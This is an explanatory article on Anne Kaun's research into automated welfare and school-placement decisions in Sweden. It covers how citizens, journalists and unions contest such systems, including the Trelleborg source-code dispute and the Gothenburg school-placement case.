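# Anne Kaun on how the public can resist automated decisions by the state

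## Anne Kaun's research and automated welfare decisions in Sweden

Anne Kaun is a professor of media and communication studies at Södertörn University in Stockholm. She studies what happens when public authorities use software to make decisions about people, such as whether they receive parental benefit or income support, or which school a child will attend. Part of her work is about resistance by applicants who think a decision is wrong, journalists who want to see the code, and trade unions and campaign groups that want a system changed or withdrawn. Most of her cases are Swedish. The public's right to read official documents is unusually old in Sweden, and the country's large authorities began to computerise in the 1970s.

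Kaun wrote her doctoral thesis on young people and civic life in Estonia, then studied how Occupy Wall Street, Occupy Stockholm and Occupy Latvia used media, according to Södertörn University's profile *Anne Kaun*. Since 2021 she has led several projects on automated welfare. Academia Europaea's entry *Anne Kaun* lists a study of the Baltic Sea region, a wider European study and a fellowship from the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation that runs to 2028. A newer project, which the university describes in *Digital Vulnerabilities in Automated Welfare*, is about the cyber threats and biases that automation can bring into schools, health care and social services.

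Kaun, a media scholar, moved from studying social media to studying benefit offices, according to an interview by the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, *Automated decision-making challenges trust in authorities*. People associate social platforms with algorithms that steer what they see, which can make them distrustful, and she wanted to know what happens when authorities adopt similar tools. Her fellowship project, described in the foundation's *How do automated decisions by public authorities affect our view of democracy?*, starts with the staff of public authorities because they link citizens to the state.

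When Kaun began her research, the Swedish Public Employment Service had already laid off 1,700 employees and closed offices, especially outside the big cities, after budget cuts of about 2.9 billion kronor. Job seekers now registered online and got a telephone or video call within a month. Kaun and Taranu (2020) described these changes in *Automating Society Report 2020*, a survey of European countries by the watchdog organisation AlgorithmWatch. Kaun told the foundation that Swedes trust their authorities more than people in other countries do, and asked whether that would change once people dealt with chatbots instead of case managers. She planned to study this through surveys, interviews and workshops.

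### What an automated decision is

Automated decision-making (ADM) means handing all or part of a decision about a person to a digital system. The term covers both software that grants or refuses a benefit by itself and software that prepares a decision for an official to sign. Lawyers and computer scientists did most of the early research on it. Lomborg, Kaun and Scott Hansen, in *Automated decision-making* (2023), traced how social scientists joined them and argued for an approach that starts from the people involved.

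A rule-based system follows fixed, written rules. It might compare the income on an application with the tax authority's records, refuse the application if the income is above a limit, and otherwise go on to the next test. Programmers call a branching series of such tests a decision tree. In Sweden, these systems usually take the form of robotic process automation (RPA), software that does repetitive tasks a clerk would otherwise do. Kaun and Taranu give the example of Nacka, a municipality in Stockholm county, which named its software Yasmine and wrote 200 rules for economic support decisions and 15 for adult education.

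A predictive system estimates a probability from patterns in past data. Kaun (2026), in the essay *AI – den bättre byråkraten?* ("AI: the better bureaucrat?"), describes one in Rotterdam that looks for possible benefit fraud. It calculates a risk score between 0 and 1 for each person from 315 data points, including age, sex, language skills, neighbourhood and a caseworker's assessment. The people it flags face an investigation with interviews and home visits.

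This difference affects how people can object. An official can point to the rule behind a rejection, and the applicant can argue that the rule is unlawful or that the income figure is wrong. A risk score gives an applicant much less to dispute because it is based on how people with similar data have behaved. She can get a high score even if she is honest and her file contains no errors. Kaun regards rule-based software as an extension of ordinary bureaucracy, which also follows rules, but she sees a different logic in generative AI, which calculates what is likely.

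In the same essay Kaun sorts the systems in public administration by what they are for:

- Digital platforms stand between citizens and caseworkers. Her examples are the Social Insurance Agency's app and the health-care service 1177, with its chatbots.
- Case-handling systems make or support decisions, as when the Public Employment Service processes job seekers' activity reports or the municipality of Trelleborg handles applications for income support.
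- Some systems tailor a service to the individual, such as school software that adapts the teaching to each pupil.
- Fraud-detection systems look for people who may be cheating. Kaun calls this a growing area and cites the Social Insurance Agency's AI tool for scoring risk.

Some of these systems are far more visible to the public than others. People generally know when they are arguing with a chatbot, but an applicant given a risk score inside the agency may notice only that her money is late. Kaun similarly distinguishes outward-facing automation from automation inside authorities, and she writes that the biggest problems have arisen where authorities brought AI into their internal processes.

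Even officials can find it hard to dispute an automated result. The Public Employment Service also used ADM to check the finances of companies that wanted a subsidy for hiring the long-term unemployed. The software rated each company green for eligible, yellow for a further manual check or red for not eligible. One of Kaun and Taranu's interviewees said caseworkers had limited ability to challenge the rating. Applicants, who may not know the rating exists, are even less able to challenge it.

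### Fifteen agencies out of 321

Nobody had a full list of these systems, so in November 2019 Kaun and Taranu tried to make one. They sent a records request to 321 government agencies and supporting units, asking whether they worked with automated decision-making and in which areas. The request, reproduced in Kaun's 2020 slides *Tracking algorithms in the social welfare system*, covered all automated decisions "with direct effects for a person" that drew on that person's own data, and explicitly included robotic process automation.

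By the end of the month, 213 agencies had replied, 84 had not answered in time, and the researchers could not reach the remaining 24. Only 15 agencies, about 7% of those that replied, reported any automated decision-making. Kaun and Taranu put the Pensions Agency, the Social Insurance Agency and the Tax Agency at the forefront of its use.

Fifteen is a surprisingly low number for a country that wanted to lead in the field, and the replies give reason to doubt it. Several agencies wrote back to ask what ADM meant, and others explained at length how they understood the term. Some respondents counted only RPA, while others included algorithms in outside services they relied on, such as social media tools. The broader reading would raise the count, but an undercount still looks more likely, because an official who associates "automated decision-making" with robots or AI can easily overlook a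 computer routine that has issued decisions for decades. Kaun concluded in the slides that the definition and understanding of algorithms in social welfare were unstable.

A year later, however, the Swedish National Audit Office reported in *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) that it was common for computers to make official decisions. According to its summary, the audit covered parental benefit, the annual income taxation of private individuals and learner's permits for drivers. These findings are compatible with the count of 15, because Kaun and Taranu counted agencies, and one tax agency can issue decisions to most of the adult population. The auditors also used a much wider definition of automation. According to Kaun's essay, they dated automation in government back to the computerisation of the 1970s.

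Counts of automation in Swedish municipalities vary even more. A 2019 report by Lupita Svensson, a social work researcher at Lund University, found robotic process automation in the social-benefit administration of 16 of the 290 municipalities, and only Trelleborg had fully automated the decisions. In 2024 AI Sweden, a national centre for applied AI, used news stories, municipal websites and an AI research agent to find 1,008 "AI-related initiatives" in 263 municipalities. Some of the increase is surely real, but Kaun warns that an "initiative" could be anything from a single training session to a complex working system. She also warns that such maps soon go out of date, since many projects are short pilots that never become permanent.

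This confusion is a practical obstacle for citizens, who cannot ask about or appeal against a system they have never heard of. Even a research team with a carefully worded request got no usable answer from a third of the agencies in 2019. The answers it did get were self-reported, so an agency that did not think of its software as ADM could answer no in good faith.

### Public documents and the ombudsmen

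Kaun and Taranu relied on the principle of public access, the constitutional rule that documents held by Swedish authorities are open unless a law makes them secret. The rule goes back to the Freedom of the Press Act of 1766, which abolished censorship and gave citizens the right to access government archives. It was the first law anywhere to do so, according to the Library of Congress, *250 Years of Press Freedom in Sweden* (2016). The right is now in chapter 2 of the current Freedom of the Press Act, one of Sweden's fundamental laws.

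Foreigners also have this right, and a person who asks for a document can generally stay anonymous and need not give a reason. Reading a document at the authority's premises is free. According to the Council of Europe's *Baseline Evaluation Report* (2024) on Sweden, a recording that people can read only with technical aids also counts as a document. It becomes an official document if an authority holds it and has either received it or drawn it up. One issue in a court case over Trelleborg was whether the source code of a welfare system qualifies.

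The limits of this right matter just as much to someone investigating an algorithm. The right covers only documents, so an agency asked "In which process is your agency using ADM?" has nothing to hand over if no document contains the answer. Drafts and memoranda are excluded unless the authority keeps them on file, which may make much of the thinking behind a pilot project unavailable. The law requires an authority to release a public document "as soon as possible" but sets no deadline, so the 84 agencies that missed the researchers' cut-off had not necessarily broken any rule.

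Authorities can also keep information secret to protect certain interests, which the Government Offices of Sweden list in *The principle of public access to official documents*. These include the personal and economic circumstances of individuals, whose data welfare systems hold, and the inspection and control activities of authorities, which plausibly include fraud detection. A separate secrecy act sets out detailed provisions for protecting these interests in more than 450 sections. Under some provisions, information is public unless the authority can show that disclosure would do harm, while under others it is secret unless the authority can rule harm out.

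Few of the provisions let an authority weigh the public interest in a particular disclosure, and the Council of Europe's experts could not conclude that Swedish law fully respects that principle. An authority may therefore be unable to consider the argument that the public ought to know how a benefit algorithm works. The experts also criticised the treatment of private bodies, which have to open their files only if the secrecy act lists them. This gap could matter more over time, since Kaun and Taranu found that private companies are increasingly taking over the automation.

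A person whose request an authority refuses can appeal to a court free of charge, in most cases to one of the four administrative courts of appeal. The other option is to complain to the Parliamentary Ombudsmen (JO). According to the Riksdag's page *The Parliamentary Ombudsmen (JO)*, anybody who feels that an authority has treated them wrongly can do so. The Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, appoints four ombudsmen to check that authorities and courts follow the law and respect people's rights. They also carry out inspections and open their own enquiries.

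The Parliamentary Ombudsmen (JO) can mostly only criticize. They can state that an authority acted unlawfully or inappropriately and propose better routines, but the authority does not have to obey. They also have stronger powers, which they describe in *A Parliamentary agency*: they can prosecute an official who has committed a crime in office, recommend changes in the law and refer a case to a regular supervisory authority. None of these powers lets them fine a municipality or change a benefit decision. It still makes sense to complain to JO when an authority does not answer. In the Trelleborg dispute, a journalist went to court and a trade union went to JO.

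### Where resistance comes into Kaun's work

Kaun's fullest treatment of the subject is a book written with Anu Masso, a researcher at Tallinn University of Technology. *The Data Welfare State* (Kaun and Masso, 2025) uses its title phrase for a welfare state whose services depend on data and automation. Masso and Kaun explain in a conference abstract that they chose Estonia, Germany and Sweden because the countries represent the transitional, corporatist and social democratic models of welfare. The book combines a representative survey of 4,501 people across the three countries with qualitative and historical material.

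Assem Hemmat (2025) outlines the book in a *Book review* for the journal *Nordicom Review*. The first chapter traces the shared history of welfare and computing. The second is about mundanisation, the process by which a complex technology gets an everyday meaning as some of its features are stressed and others forgotten. The third reports the survey. The fourth covers resistance. It treats data welfare as a political matter, documents forms of civic engagement and presents people with scenarios from sensitive areas. The conclusion discusses how to rebuild the system.

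Kaun had described much the same plan in *Rethinking the Digital Welfare State*, her final report on the grant behind the book, which the funder, Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, published. She named three themes: implementation, experiences and resistance. She used "resistance" to mean the possibilities "to resist and influence the transformation of the welfare state from below". This broad meaning covers both a group that lobbies for better rules and a person who refuses to use a chatbot. Her material included expert interviews with civil society groups, watchdog organisations and data ombudsmen. These interviewees know the field well and can say what they tried and what they want, but their accounts are weaker evidence of how often an ordinary applicant gets a decision changed.

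Readers have to piece together Kaun's position on resistance from several works, which she wrote with different people and for different purposes. She mapped the agencies with Taranu and wrote the book with Masso. She wrote the 2026 essay alone, but it is mainly about how AI affects bureaucracy. In 2019 the typical Swedish case was a decision tree that an official could print out, while by 2026 Kaun was writing about risk scores and language models. What she learned about contesting the decision tree may not apply to these newer systems.

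## What individuals can do alone, and what limits them

Kaun's most hopeful account of what one person can do about an algorithm concerns a search engine. She wrote it with Julia Velkova, then a media researcher at the University of Helsinki. *Algorithmic resistance* (Velkova and Kaun, 2021; first published online in 2019) argues that researchers had concentrated on the harm algorithms do and said little about how users can resist. Its example is Johanna Burai, a Swedish design student who changed what people saw when they searched Google for a picture of a hand.

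### World White Web

In 2015 Burai needed a picture of a hand for an assignment, but Google's image search showed her only white hands and pictograms. She first suspected that Google was tailoring the results to her location, so she asked a friend in South Africa to run the same search, and the friend got identical results. A search for "black hand" brought up mostly pictograms and illustrations, and "African hand" brought up white hands holding black hands or reaching towards them.

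Burai knew little about how the search engine worked, so she asked people who specialise in raising pages in search results. They told her it was nearly impossible to influence Google in this way. Google's PageRank algorithm treats a page as more important if many other sites link to it, especially sites that rank highly themselves. The specialists said she would need many such sites to upload her pictures without changing the file names. International news outlets like the BBC and The Guardian would help most, and local media much less.

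Burai took six photographs of friends' non-white hands and put them on a website called World White Web, which she launched in May 2015. She chose a .net address over a Swedish one, wrote a press release about Google's discriminatory results and asked a few friends to share the project on Twitter and Facebook. The online magazine Dazed soon published an article with all six photographs. Fader and BuzzFeed followed, and Swedish public radio interviewed her. Within months, several of the pictures had reached the top results. Their positions kept changing, but according to her, some were usually in the top ten.

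That is a remarkable result for a student with six photographs, but it is a single case, and much of the information about it comes from Burai. Velkova and Kaun do not compare "hand" with a similar search that nobody campaigned about, so changes Google made for its own reasons could explain part of the shift. They do mention another artist, Gretchen Andrew, who got her paintings about cancer patients to the top of the mostly clinical image results for "ovarian cancer", which makes it less likely that Burai was simply lucky.

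Velkova and Kaun call this kind of action repair politics, by which they mean correcting an algorithm's biased output by working within its logic. Burai accepted Google's rule that pictures on well-linked sites come first, and used it to get a result its designers had not intended, without changing Google's code. Velkova and Kaun call this form of resistance "complicit" because it takes the algorithm's power for granted and starts only after the algorithm has produced its results.

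Velkova and Kaun draw on two earlier theorists to defend the word "resistance". James Scott, who studied class conflict in a Malaysian village, argued in 1985 that most resistance is cautious, unorganised and individual. It leaves the powerful in place but keeps testing the limits of their power. From the French theorist Michel de Certeau they take the term "tactics", which describes the moves of people who have no territory of their own and must use openings in a space that somebody else controls. These people can make gains but have no secure way to keep them. Google can change its ranking at any time, and Velkova and Kaun thought that Burai's results would probably not last.

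Velkova and Kaun acknowledge other limits too. Burai changed the results of one search but left the biases in all others. She depended on the press, so she was hardly acting alone. People who want to strengthen a prejudice or promote extremism can use the same method. They also write that users alone are not responsible for correcting the power imbalances that algorithms produce, and they name regulation as another way to resist.

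### Why a claimant cannot do the same

Velkova and Kaun mention public administration as an area where algorithms make decisions, but they do not test repair politics there. Judging by how search engines and benefit systems work, Burai's method would mostly fail in public administration. Anybody can add material to the web, and enough links will push one picture above another in a search ranking. But a benefit decision depends on the law, official registers and the claimant's own file, so sharing material online will not overturn a rejection.

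Burai could also repeat her search as often as she liked and have a friend abroad check it. A claimant sees only her own decision and usually cannot tell whether the software treated a similar person differently. Experimenting is riskier for her too, because changing her answers to see what the system does could lead to a fraud investigation, while Burai would have lost little if her campaign had failed.

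The closest a person can honestly come to repairing an automated decision is to correct the data behind it, such as a wrong income figure, so that the same code gives a different result. This works better against a rule-based system than against a risk score. The claimant can also appeal, go to the press, or sue, as a parent in Gothenburg did over a school placement. Publicity is the part of Burai's campaign that transfers best to automated decisions, but it requires an interested journalist.

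### Rights that people do not know they have

A claimant can do these things only if she knows there is something to challenge. In *Automation scenarios*, Kaun, Larsson and Masso (2024) used the three-country survey from *The Data Welfare State* to study what the public thinks of ADM. Between 18 October and 9 November 2021, the research company Kantar Sifo surveyed 1,500 people in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden, all aged 18 to 75. Only 15% to 17% of the people it approached took part. That is normal for an online panel, as the researchers note, but such a panel probably misses many of the people who have most trouble with online services.

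Respondents rated how aware they were of their rights when authorities use their data for automated decisions. When Södertörn University announced the first results, Kaun said that people were generally not aware of these rights. These were self-ratings, and people can easily think they know a right when they don't. Kaun, Larsson and Masso also cite earlier research in which only a minority of citizens knew that the public sector used automated decision-making.

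An applicant who does not know that software prepared her rejection may blame the caseworker or herself. If she suspects the software, she still has to know that the law offers her some protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions that significantly affect them. In a chapter on workplaces in Vinge and Fjaestad's *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), Gerard Rinse Oosterwijk and Simon Vinge write that the burden of proof makes this right difficult to enforce. A benefit claimant who cannot see inside the system plausibly faces the same difficulty.

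Kaun, Larsson and Masso described three invented systems because people find real ones hard to judge. In the first, job seekers answer 20 questions, and the software sorts them into groups that get different training and support. The second uses data such as the parents' income, education and drug use and the local crime rate to calculate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. The score automatically triggers measures such as a home visit. In the third, the police use facial recognition and stop, search and question anyone who matches a database, although the system has a fairly high rate of false matches.

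Respondents reacted to three statements about each system on a scale from 1 to 4. A higher average means a more positive attitude:

| Scenario | Estonia | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting job seekers | 2.27 | 2.47 | 2.35 |
| Scoring risks to children | 2.85 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| Facial recognition by police | 2.83 | 2.71 | 2.67 |

The middle of the scale is 2.5, so people in all three countries leaned slightly against sorting job seekers and slightly in favour of the other two systems. This is surprising, since a wrong result in those two can lead to a visit from social workers or a police search. The differences between countries are small, and Kaun, Larsson and Masso attribute them to national traditions, such as Sweden's strong regard for children's rights, but the numbers only weakly support such explanations.

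Differences between individuals matter more for resistance. Respondents who said they knew their rights were more negative about scoring risks to children, significantly so in Estonia and Germany. They were also more negative about facial recognition, but significantly so only in Sweden. Knowing their rights was not significantly linked to their views on sorting job seekers. People who trusted institutions such as parliament, the police and the courts also tended to be more negative about the automated systems, although the link was not significant for sorting job seekers in Sweden. Perhaps these people trust the officials who work there and do not want software to replace them.

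In all three countries, better-educated people were more sceptical about automated sorting of job seekers, but in Germany and Sweden they were more positive about facial recognition. Kaun, Larsson and Masso speculate that highly educated people do not expect the police to stop them by mistake. If so, they may see less need than others for a written complaint, even though they are the best equipped to write one.

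### Kringla and the telephone

A person can also refuse to use a chatbot, which takes less knowledge than making a legal complaint and counts as resistance in Kaun's broad sense. In Södertälje, a municipality near Stockholm, the chatbot Kringla has about 200 chats a month, while the municipality gets 1,800 emails and 7,500 phone calls. The chatbot's share is about 2% of these contacts, which at first sight suggests that many people are refusing to use it.

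Kaun and Maris Männiste studied Kringla for another chapter of *Algorithmic Rule*, and they do not present these figures as a protest. The municipality plans an information campaign to attract more users, so its staff apparently think many residents have never heard of the chatbot. Others may phone because Kringla cannot help them. Municipal staff write all its answers in advance, and the software only tries to match each question to one of them. The answer is often a link to the municipality's website. Users cannot log in, so Kringla cannot answer questions about their own applications. In one example, a user asks why it is called Kringla, and it replies that it does not quite understand and asks the user to try again.

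A resident used to be able to describe her situation in her own words, and a caseworker would do much of the work of matching it to the right category. With a chatbot, she has to find the right keywords herself. She also has to know which authority is responsible, because a municipal chatbot can typically answer questions only about its own organisation. Kaun and Männiste call this "domain knowledge", and a first-time applicant is unlikely to have much of it. *The hidden costs of digital self service* argues similarly that online self-service in Brazil and Norway shifts burdens to the citizens who need welfare.

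Chatbots have advantages. About 30% of Kringla's chats take place outside normal working hours, and Kaun and Männiste cite Norwegian research in which welfare chatbots handled as many enquiries at busy times as 220 employees could. Someone who only wants to find a form may well prefer a chatbot to a telephone queue. But Kaun and Männiste point out that users can opt out of social media platforms but not of the welfare state. A resident who phones to avoid the chatbot still needs the authority's decision, and software may help to make it.

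### Help at the service centre

Some people who get stuck online go to an office. In the talk *Automating Welfare*, Kaun (2023) described a woman struggling to add information to a digital welfare application. Staff at the institution's service centre told her to click through the platform step by step, which they called digital self-help. Kaun used this example from her research to illustrate a problem, but it does not show how common the problem is.

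Staff at Sweden's state service centres routinely help people with online services. They explain what each agency is responsible for and what to do next, according to the National Government Service Centre's *How we guide you*, so they do some of the sorting that a chatbot leaves to the citizen. The agency's *Summing up 2021* reports 2.2 million visitors in a year, 97% of whom said they got the help they needed. These are the agency's own figures, and a visitor can be happy with the help she got with a form even if her application later fails. Still, demand for human help is clearly high, even in a country as digital as Sweden.

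Kaun argued in the talk that no digital service will work smoothly for everyone, and that authorities should learn from where people get stuck. In the meantime, the staff and the visitor make the existing system work by clicking through the form together. The application then arrives online like any other, and the agency may never notice that the applicant could not have sent it by herself.

### Resistance that improves the system

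Burai's campaign similarly left Google with a better image search. In *Avoiding While Gaming, Optimizing While Taming* (2025), Thomas Zenkl, a sociologist at the University of Graz, argued more generally that people who resist an algorithm may end up repairing it, that those who game a system may help its owners optimise it, and that disruption may even become necessary to keep a system stable. Ganesh and Moss argued in *Resistance and refusal to algorithmic harms* (2022) that big technology companies turn the dominant kind of resistance into design fixes.

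Velkova and Kaun could accept all this, since they themselves call repair politics complicit. They defend it because people who searched for "hand" got different results afterwards. The same reasoning applies to welfare. If an authority corrects a faulty rule after a complaint, its system becomes more accurate and perhaps harder to abolish, but the next applicant gets the money she is entitled to. Claimants who need to pay the rent will probably be satisfied with that, even though critics who want the authority to stop automating will not.

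A more serious problem is that "resistance" can come to mean almost anything. Scott thought that people who resist must intend to, even if they hide it. Zenkl (2024), in *Exploring Algorithmic Resistance and Breaching*, drops this condition because it would exclude the many people who do not know that an algorithm is influencing them. He admits that a broader concept explains less, and that researchers may arbitrarily label other people's behaviour as resistance. He proposes starting with "friction", the experience that something about a system does not feel right, but concedes that friction can also lead people to accept the system.

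Other scholars have not agreed on what counts as resistance. Milan (2024), in *Resistance in the data-driven society*, lists six tactics, from avoidance and self-defence to advocacy campaigns. Zenkl (2026), in *(Re)assembling algorithmic resistance*, reviewed 106 publications and sorted them into seven clusters that differ, for example, on whether resistance has to be intentional or visible.

Zenkl does not count mistrust alone as resistance, so the Swedish survey respondents who disliked an imaginary system were not resisting. A resident of Södertälje who tried Kringla, got an apology and angrily phoned instead might be. The monthly totals do not distinguish her from someone who phoned because she had never heard of Kringla, which would not be resistance.

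## Demanding records and going to court: Trelleborg and Gothenburg

Trelleborg, a municipality of about 46,000 people in the far south of Sweden, was the first in the country to let software decide on social assistance, which helps people who cannot support themselves pay for housing, food, clothes, a telephone and internet access. The software came into use in 2017, and a journalist and a trade union each tried to find out how it made decisions. Kaun summarised their efforts in her 2020 slides under the heading "Suing the algorithm" and analysed them in a 2021 article. She interviewed the manager of the automation project, a civil servant who worked on it and the union's chief economist. She also read the court's decision and the union's correspondence with the Parliamentary Ombudsmen (JO).

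### How the software decides

A caseworker handles each resident's first application. Recipients then have to reapply every month, and software processes these applications. Kaun describes the software as a decision tree that checks each application against official registers. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation of welfare* reports that the applicant enters her income and expenses online, and the software compares them with the previous month's figures. It also fetches tax, income and student-loan data from a database that combines records from seven agencies. If her situation has changed significantly, the software passes the application to a caseworker. Otherwise it issues a decision in less than a minute, whereas a caseworker could take two days.

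In 2020 this system decided only about one in three reapplications, although people often call it fully automated. The others involved circumstances the software could not handle. Even so, the number of caseworkers working on these applications fell from eleven to three. The municipality said it wanted staff to spend time meeting people instead of handling documents. In 2017, 450 residents stopped relying on social assistance, compared with about 168 five years earlier, but the municipality did not credit the software alone. It was also running a programme to get the long-term unemployed back to work.

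Civil servants attended workshops before the launch, but applicants had no role in developing the system. The project leader and the civil servant told Kaun that the only real change for applicants was getting an answer sooner, and that many did not notice the automation. They meant this as reassurance, but applicants who don't notice the automation are unlikely to ask questions about it.

### The journalist and the code

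Fredrik Ramel, a journalist at Swedish public radio, asked Trelleborg for the source code but did not get it. The Danish company that wrote the software sent him back to the municipality, which owned it. He then made a formal request under the principle of public access, and appealed when Trelleborg answered that the code was not an official document. The municipality also argued that the code was a trade secret, but on 21 February 2020 the administrative court of appeal in Gothenburg ruled in Ramel's favour.

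The court pointed out that the company had developed the software for Trelleborg's specific needs and that the municipality now owned it, so no supplier had a commercial interest in keeping it secret. This reasoning helps anyone who wants to see code that an authority owns. It probably helps less when the authority only licenses a standard product, because the supplier could make a stronger trade-secret argument than Trelleborg did.

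The court also concluded that releasing the code would not harm any individual, which soon turned out to be wrong. After the ruling, journalists working with the newspaper Dagens Samhälle also requested the code. Trelleborg forwarded their request to the Danish company, and nobody checked the files for sensitive data before the journalists received them. The files contained the names and personal identity numbers of about 250 people who had apparently been in contact with the municipality about welfare. According to Kaun, the files also included information about elderly care at home.

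The data seems to have been in the code since 2017, so Ramel's request indirectly exposed a failure that nobody had reported for three years. It also gave journalists strangers' details. *Algorithm investigations* (2020), by J++, the data journalists who analysed the files, lists a follow-up article about Trelleborg reporting the leak.

### The union and the explanation

In June 2018 Simon Vinge, chief economist at Akademikerförbundet SSR, a union whose members include social workers, asked Trelleborg how its algorithm made decisions. Municipal staff met him several times and showed him a short film about the automation. He then asked for screenshots of the program that caseworkers used. After waiting almost a year, he complained to JO (in September 2019, according to AlgorithmWatch) about the delay and the lack of meaningful information, by which he meant an explanation of the decisions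 that someone who cannot program can follow.

After the complaint, Vinge received some screenshots and a flow chart of the decision tree. The timing suggests that the complaint helped, although Trelleborg maintained that it had provided everything he had asked for. Vinge disagreed, telling AlgorithmWatch that he still did not know which parameters led to a rejection.

The phrase "meaningful information" comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to such information about the logic of automated decisions that concern them. Vinge was asking on behalf of a union, not as an applicant, so he also needed a more general argument. He took it from a 2018 Swedish government report, which stressed that individuals should be able to learn about the logic and expected consequences of automation. The union argued that people cannot exercise their democratic rights without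 this knowledge.

In autumn 2020, more than a year after the complaint, Vinge had still not heard what JO thought. Kaun's account ends there, so her study does not settle whether a flow chart and some screenshots are enough. In a separate case from 2023, JO stressed that authorities must give effect to the principle of public access when they choose technical solutions, according to the ombudsmen's annual report, published by Sveriges riksdag.

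Kaun acknowledges in a note that Vinge's complaint was not formally litigation, because JO cannot impose penalties. Only Ramel went to court, and he sued over a document. Neither man asked anyone to overturn a social assistance decision.

### What the software is

Kaun uses the two disputes to study mundanisation, a term she takes from the ethnologist Robert Willim. In Trelleborg, the software began to take on an everyday meaning when a group of civil servants, who found it hard to relate to an algorithm, drew one together on a flip chart, each adding a part. Their head of administration named the result Ernst. They later dropped the name and taught themselves to say "automated handling", although the project leader admitted they still sometimes talked about the robot.

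The official definition mattered more. The project leader called the software decision support. She said each case had a civil servant who was formally accountable for it, and a person still assessed whether the applicant was available for work, which she considered the main question. "So, in that sense, we do not have fully automated decisions," she told Kaun. Ramel treated the same system as code, and Vinge treated it as a public record that the municipality had to make understandable.

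These definitions mattered because the law at the time let a municipal committee delegate its decisions to an employee, which nearly everyone outside Trelleborg took to rule out delegation to software. If the software only supported a civil servant, the municipality was within the law. But in January 2020, Vinge and the union's chair, Heike Erkers, argued in the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet that the robot was making decisions nobody had properly delegated to it, and that this was illegal.

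Kaun concludes that the definition that prevails affects how much discretion caseworkers have, whether residents can appeal and what the public can find out. Her evidence is strongest on the last point, since Trelleborg had to hand over the code once the court accepted that it was an official document. The effect on appeals is more of an inference, since she did not interview applicants, and nothing in her account suggests the ruling changed anyone's benefit. She observes that journalists and unions are "institutions of power", which have a better chance than most people of getting their definition accepted.

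### Is it better to have the code or an explanation?

Ramel won his case, and Vinge got a few images after more than a year. But the code was hard to use. It consisted of 136,000 lines of rules in 127 files, some of which seemed to contain old rules that the software no longer used. It also interacted with other programs. Without the data that the software worked on, the analysts could not be certain what the rules did, although with a lot of effort they could begin to outline a general decision tree. Vinge wrote to AlgorithmWatch that having the code made no difference.

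That is too dismissive, because a municipality chooses what to put in a flow chart and may leave out an awkward rule or describe how the system ought to work. It is harder to do this with source code. Trelleborg's files, for example, contained personal data, which no official would have drawn in a diagram. An expert can also compare the code with the law.

For an applicant, though, Vinge is right. The applicant needs to know which tests the software applied, what figures it used for her and which test she failed. The union Akademikerförbundet SSR makes this a general demand in *Din kollega har blivit en algoritm* (2023) ("Your colleague has become an algorithm"), its handbook for workplace representatives. The union insists that nobody's rights should depend on being able to program, and that handing over a pile of code is not enough. Vinge and Fjaestad likewise write in the introduction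 to *Algorithmic Rule* that open code is a good basis for scrutiny but does not by itself give citizens any influence.

The two demands work best together, because an outsider with the code can check whether the official explanation is true. But authorities have little guidance on what such an explanation should contain. Olsen and colleagues, in *The Right to Transparency in Public Governance*, found no mature standard for documentation and noted that transparency means different things for different technologies. The union wants the state to develop a common model so that municipalities don't each have to invent their own. Trelleborg's system is also an easy case, since it follows written rules. Vinge wondered how anyone would explain machine learning if a simple decision tree was so difficult to explain.

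### A river in Gothenburg

Charlotta Kronblad asked a court whether a system was lawful, which neither Ramel nor Vinge did. Kaun did not study her case. Kronblad researches digital transformation at the University of Gothenburg and has ten years of experience in the legal field, according to FEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank. She describes the case in a chapter of a book edited by Vinge and Fjaestad. She was the plaintiff, and Vinge had himself complained about Trelleborg, but Gothenburg's own auditors later confirmed much of her account.

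In spring 2020 Gothenburg used an algorithm for the first time to assign children to schools. Swedish law gives parents the school they choose unless this would prevent another child from getting a place nearby. If a city ranks children by distance, it has to use the walking or cycling route. Gothenburg's software measured in a straight line. Because a wide river divides the city, some children got places on the opposite bank, with journeys of up to an hour. Stockholm School of Economics' *Tech seminar* (2022) puts the number of children in the wrong schools at over 1,000 out of 12,000 placements, while Kronblad writes of thousands.

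Parents noticed because they could compare results. Kronblad's son and his classmates had places at eight different schools, and four children from the same block were supposed to go to four different ones. Recipients of social assistance can rarely compare their results in this way. The city eventually admitted breaking its own rule that no child should have to go more than eight kilometres to school, and offered to help the 450 children whose schools were further away.

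Kronblad chose not to appeal against her son's placement because the software had filled all the schools at once, so each mistake caused others. A child wrongly given the last place at a school displaced another child, who then took a place elsewhere, perhaps from a third. A successful appeal would move one pupil without correcting the other placements. Appeals would also favour families who knew how to make them. In May 2020 she instead asked the administrative court to review the code and the whole decision-making process. If she had won, the city would have had to redo all the placements.

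Kronblad needed the algorithm to prove her case. She repeatedly asked the city for it but received neither the code nor a formal refusal. Three months earlier, the court of appeal in the same city had ruled that Trelleborg's code was public. Ramel had been able to appeal in that case because the request was refused, but Kronblad had no decision to appeal. She instead submitted statistics on the placements and argued from them how the software must work.

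The city replied that staff had made the decisions and that the software had only supported them. It offered no evidence for this, and the court did not require any. According to the judgment, Kronblad had to "disprove the claims of the authority" and show that software had made the placements, and her statistics were not enough. She argues that the court could have asked for the code under its duty to investigate, or shifted the burden of proof to the city, as Swedish courts sometimes do when only one side has access to the evidence.

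The administrative court of appeal refused to hear Kronblad's appeal. While she was trying to take the case to the Supreme Administrative Court, the city's auditors published their report. They found that the school authority had ignored warnings from headteachers and the software developers about straight-line distances, had used wrong addresses for some schools and had not taken enough account of what parents wanted. Kronblad sent the report to the court as new evidence. The court still declined to take the case and gave no reasons, so she lost without any court finding that the algorithm was lawful.

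In *This is a complaint about bureaucratic smokeblowing, not AI*, a reply to a newspaper column by Kronblad, the Adam Smith Institute blames the council for not giving the software information about the river. Kronblad would agree with much of this. She writes that the algorithm was simple and involved no AI, and that institutions had made it impossible to inspect. Unlike the institute, she thinks legal procedure has to change as a result. She wants courts to examine the legality of the code itself, and the authority that uses an algorithm to bear the burden of proof. That seems fair in a case like hers, since Gothenburg could have produced the code far more easily than she could guess what was in it.

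### "Decision support" in both cities

Trelleborg and Gothenburg defended themselves in the same way, and both had a legal reason to. State agencies had been allowed to automate decisions since 2018, but municipalities had not, so neither city could say its software made decisions without admitting that it had broken the law.

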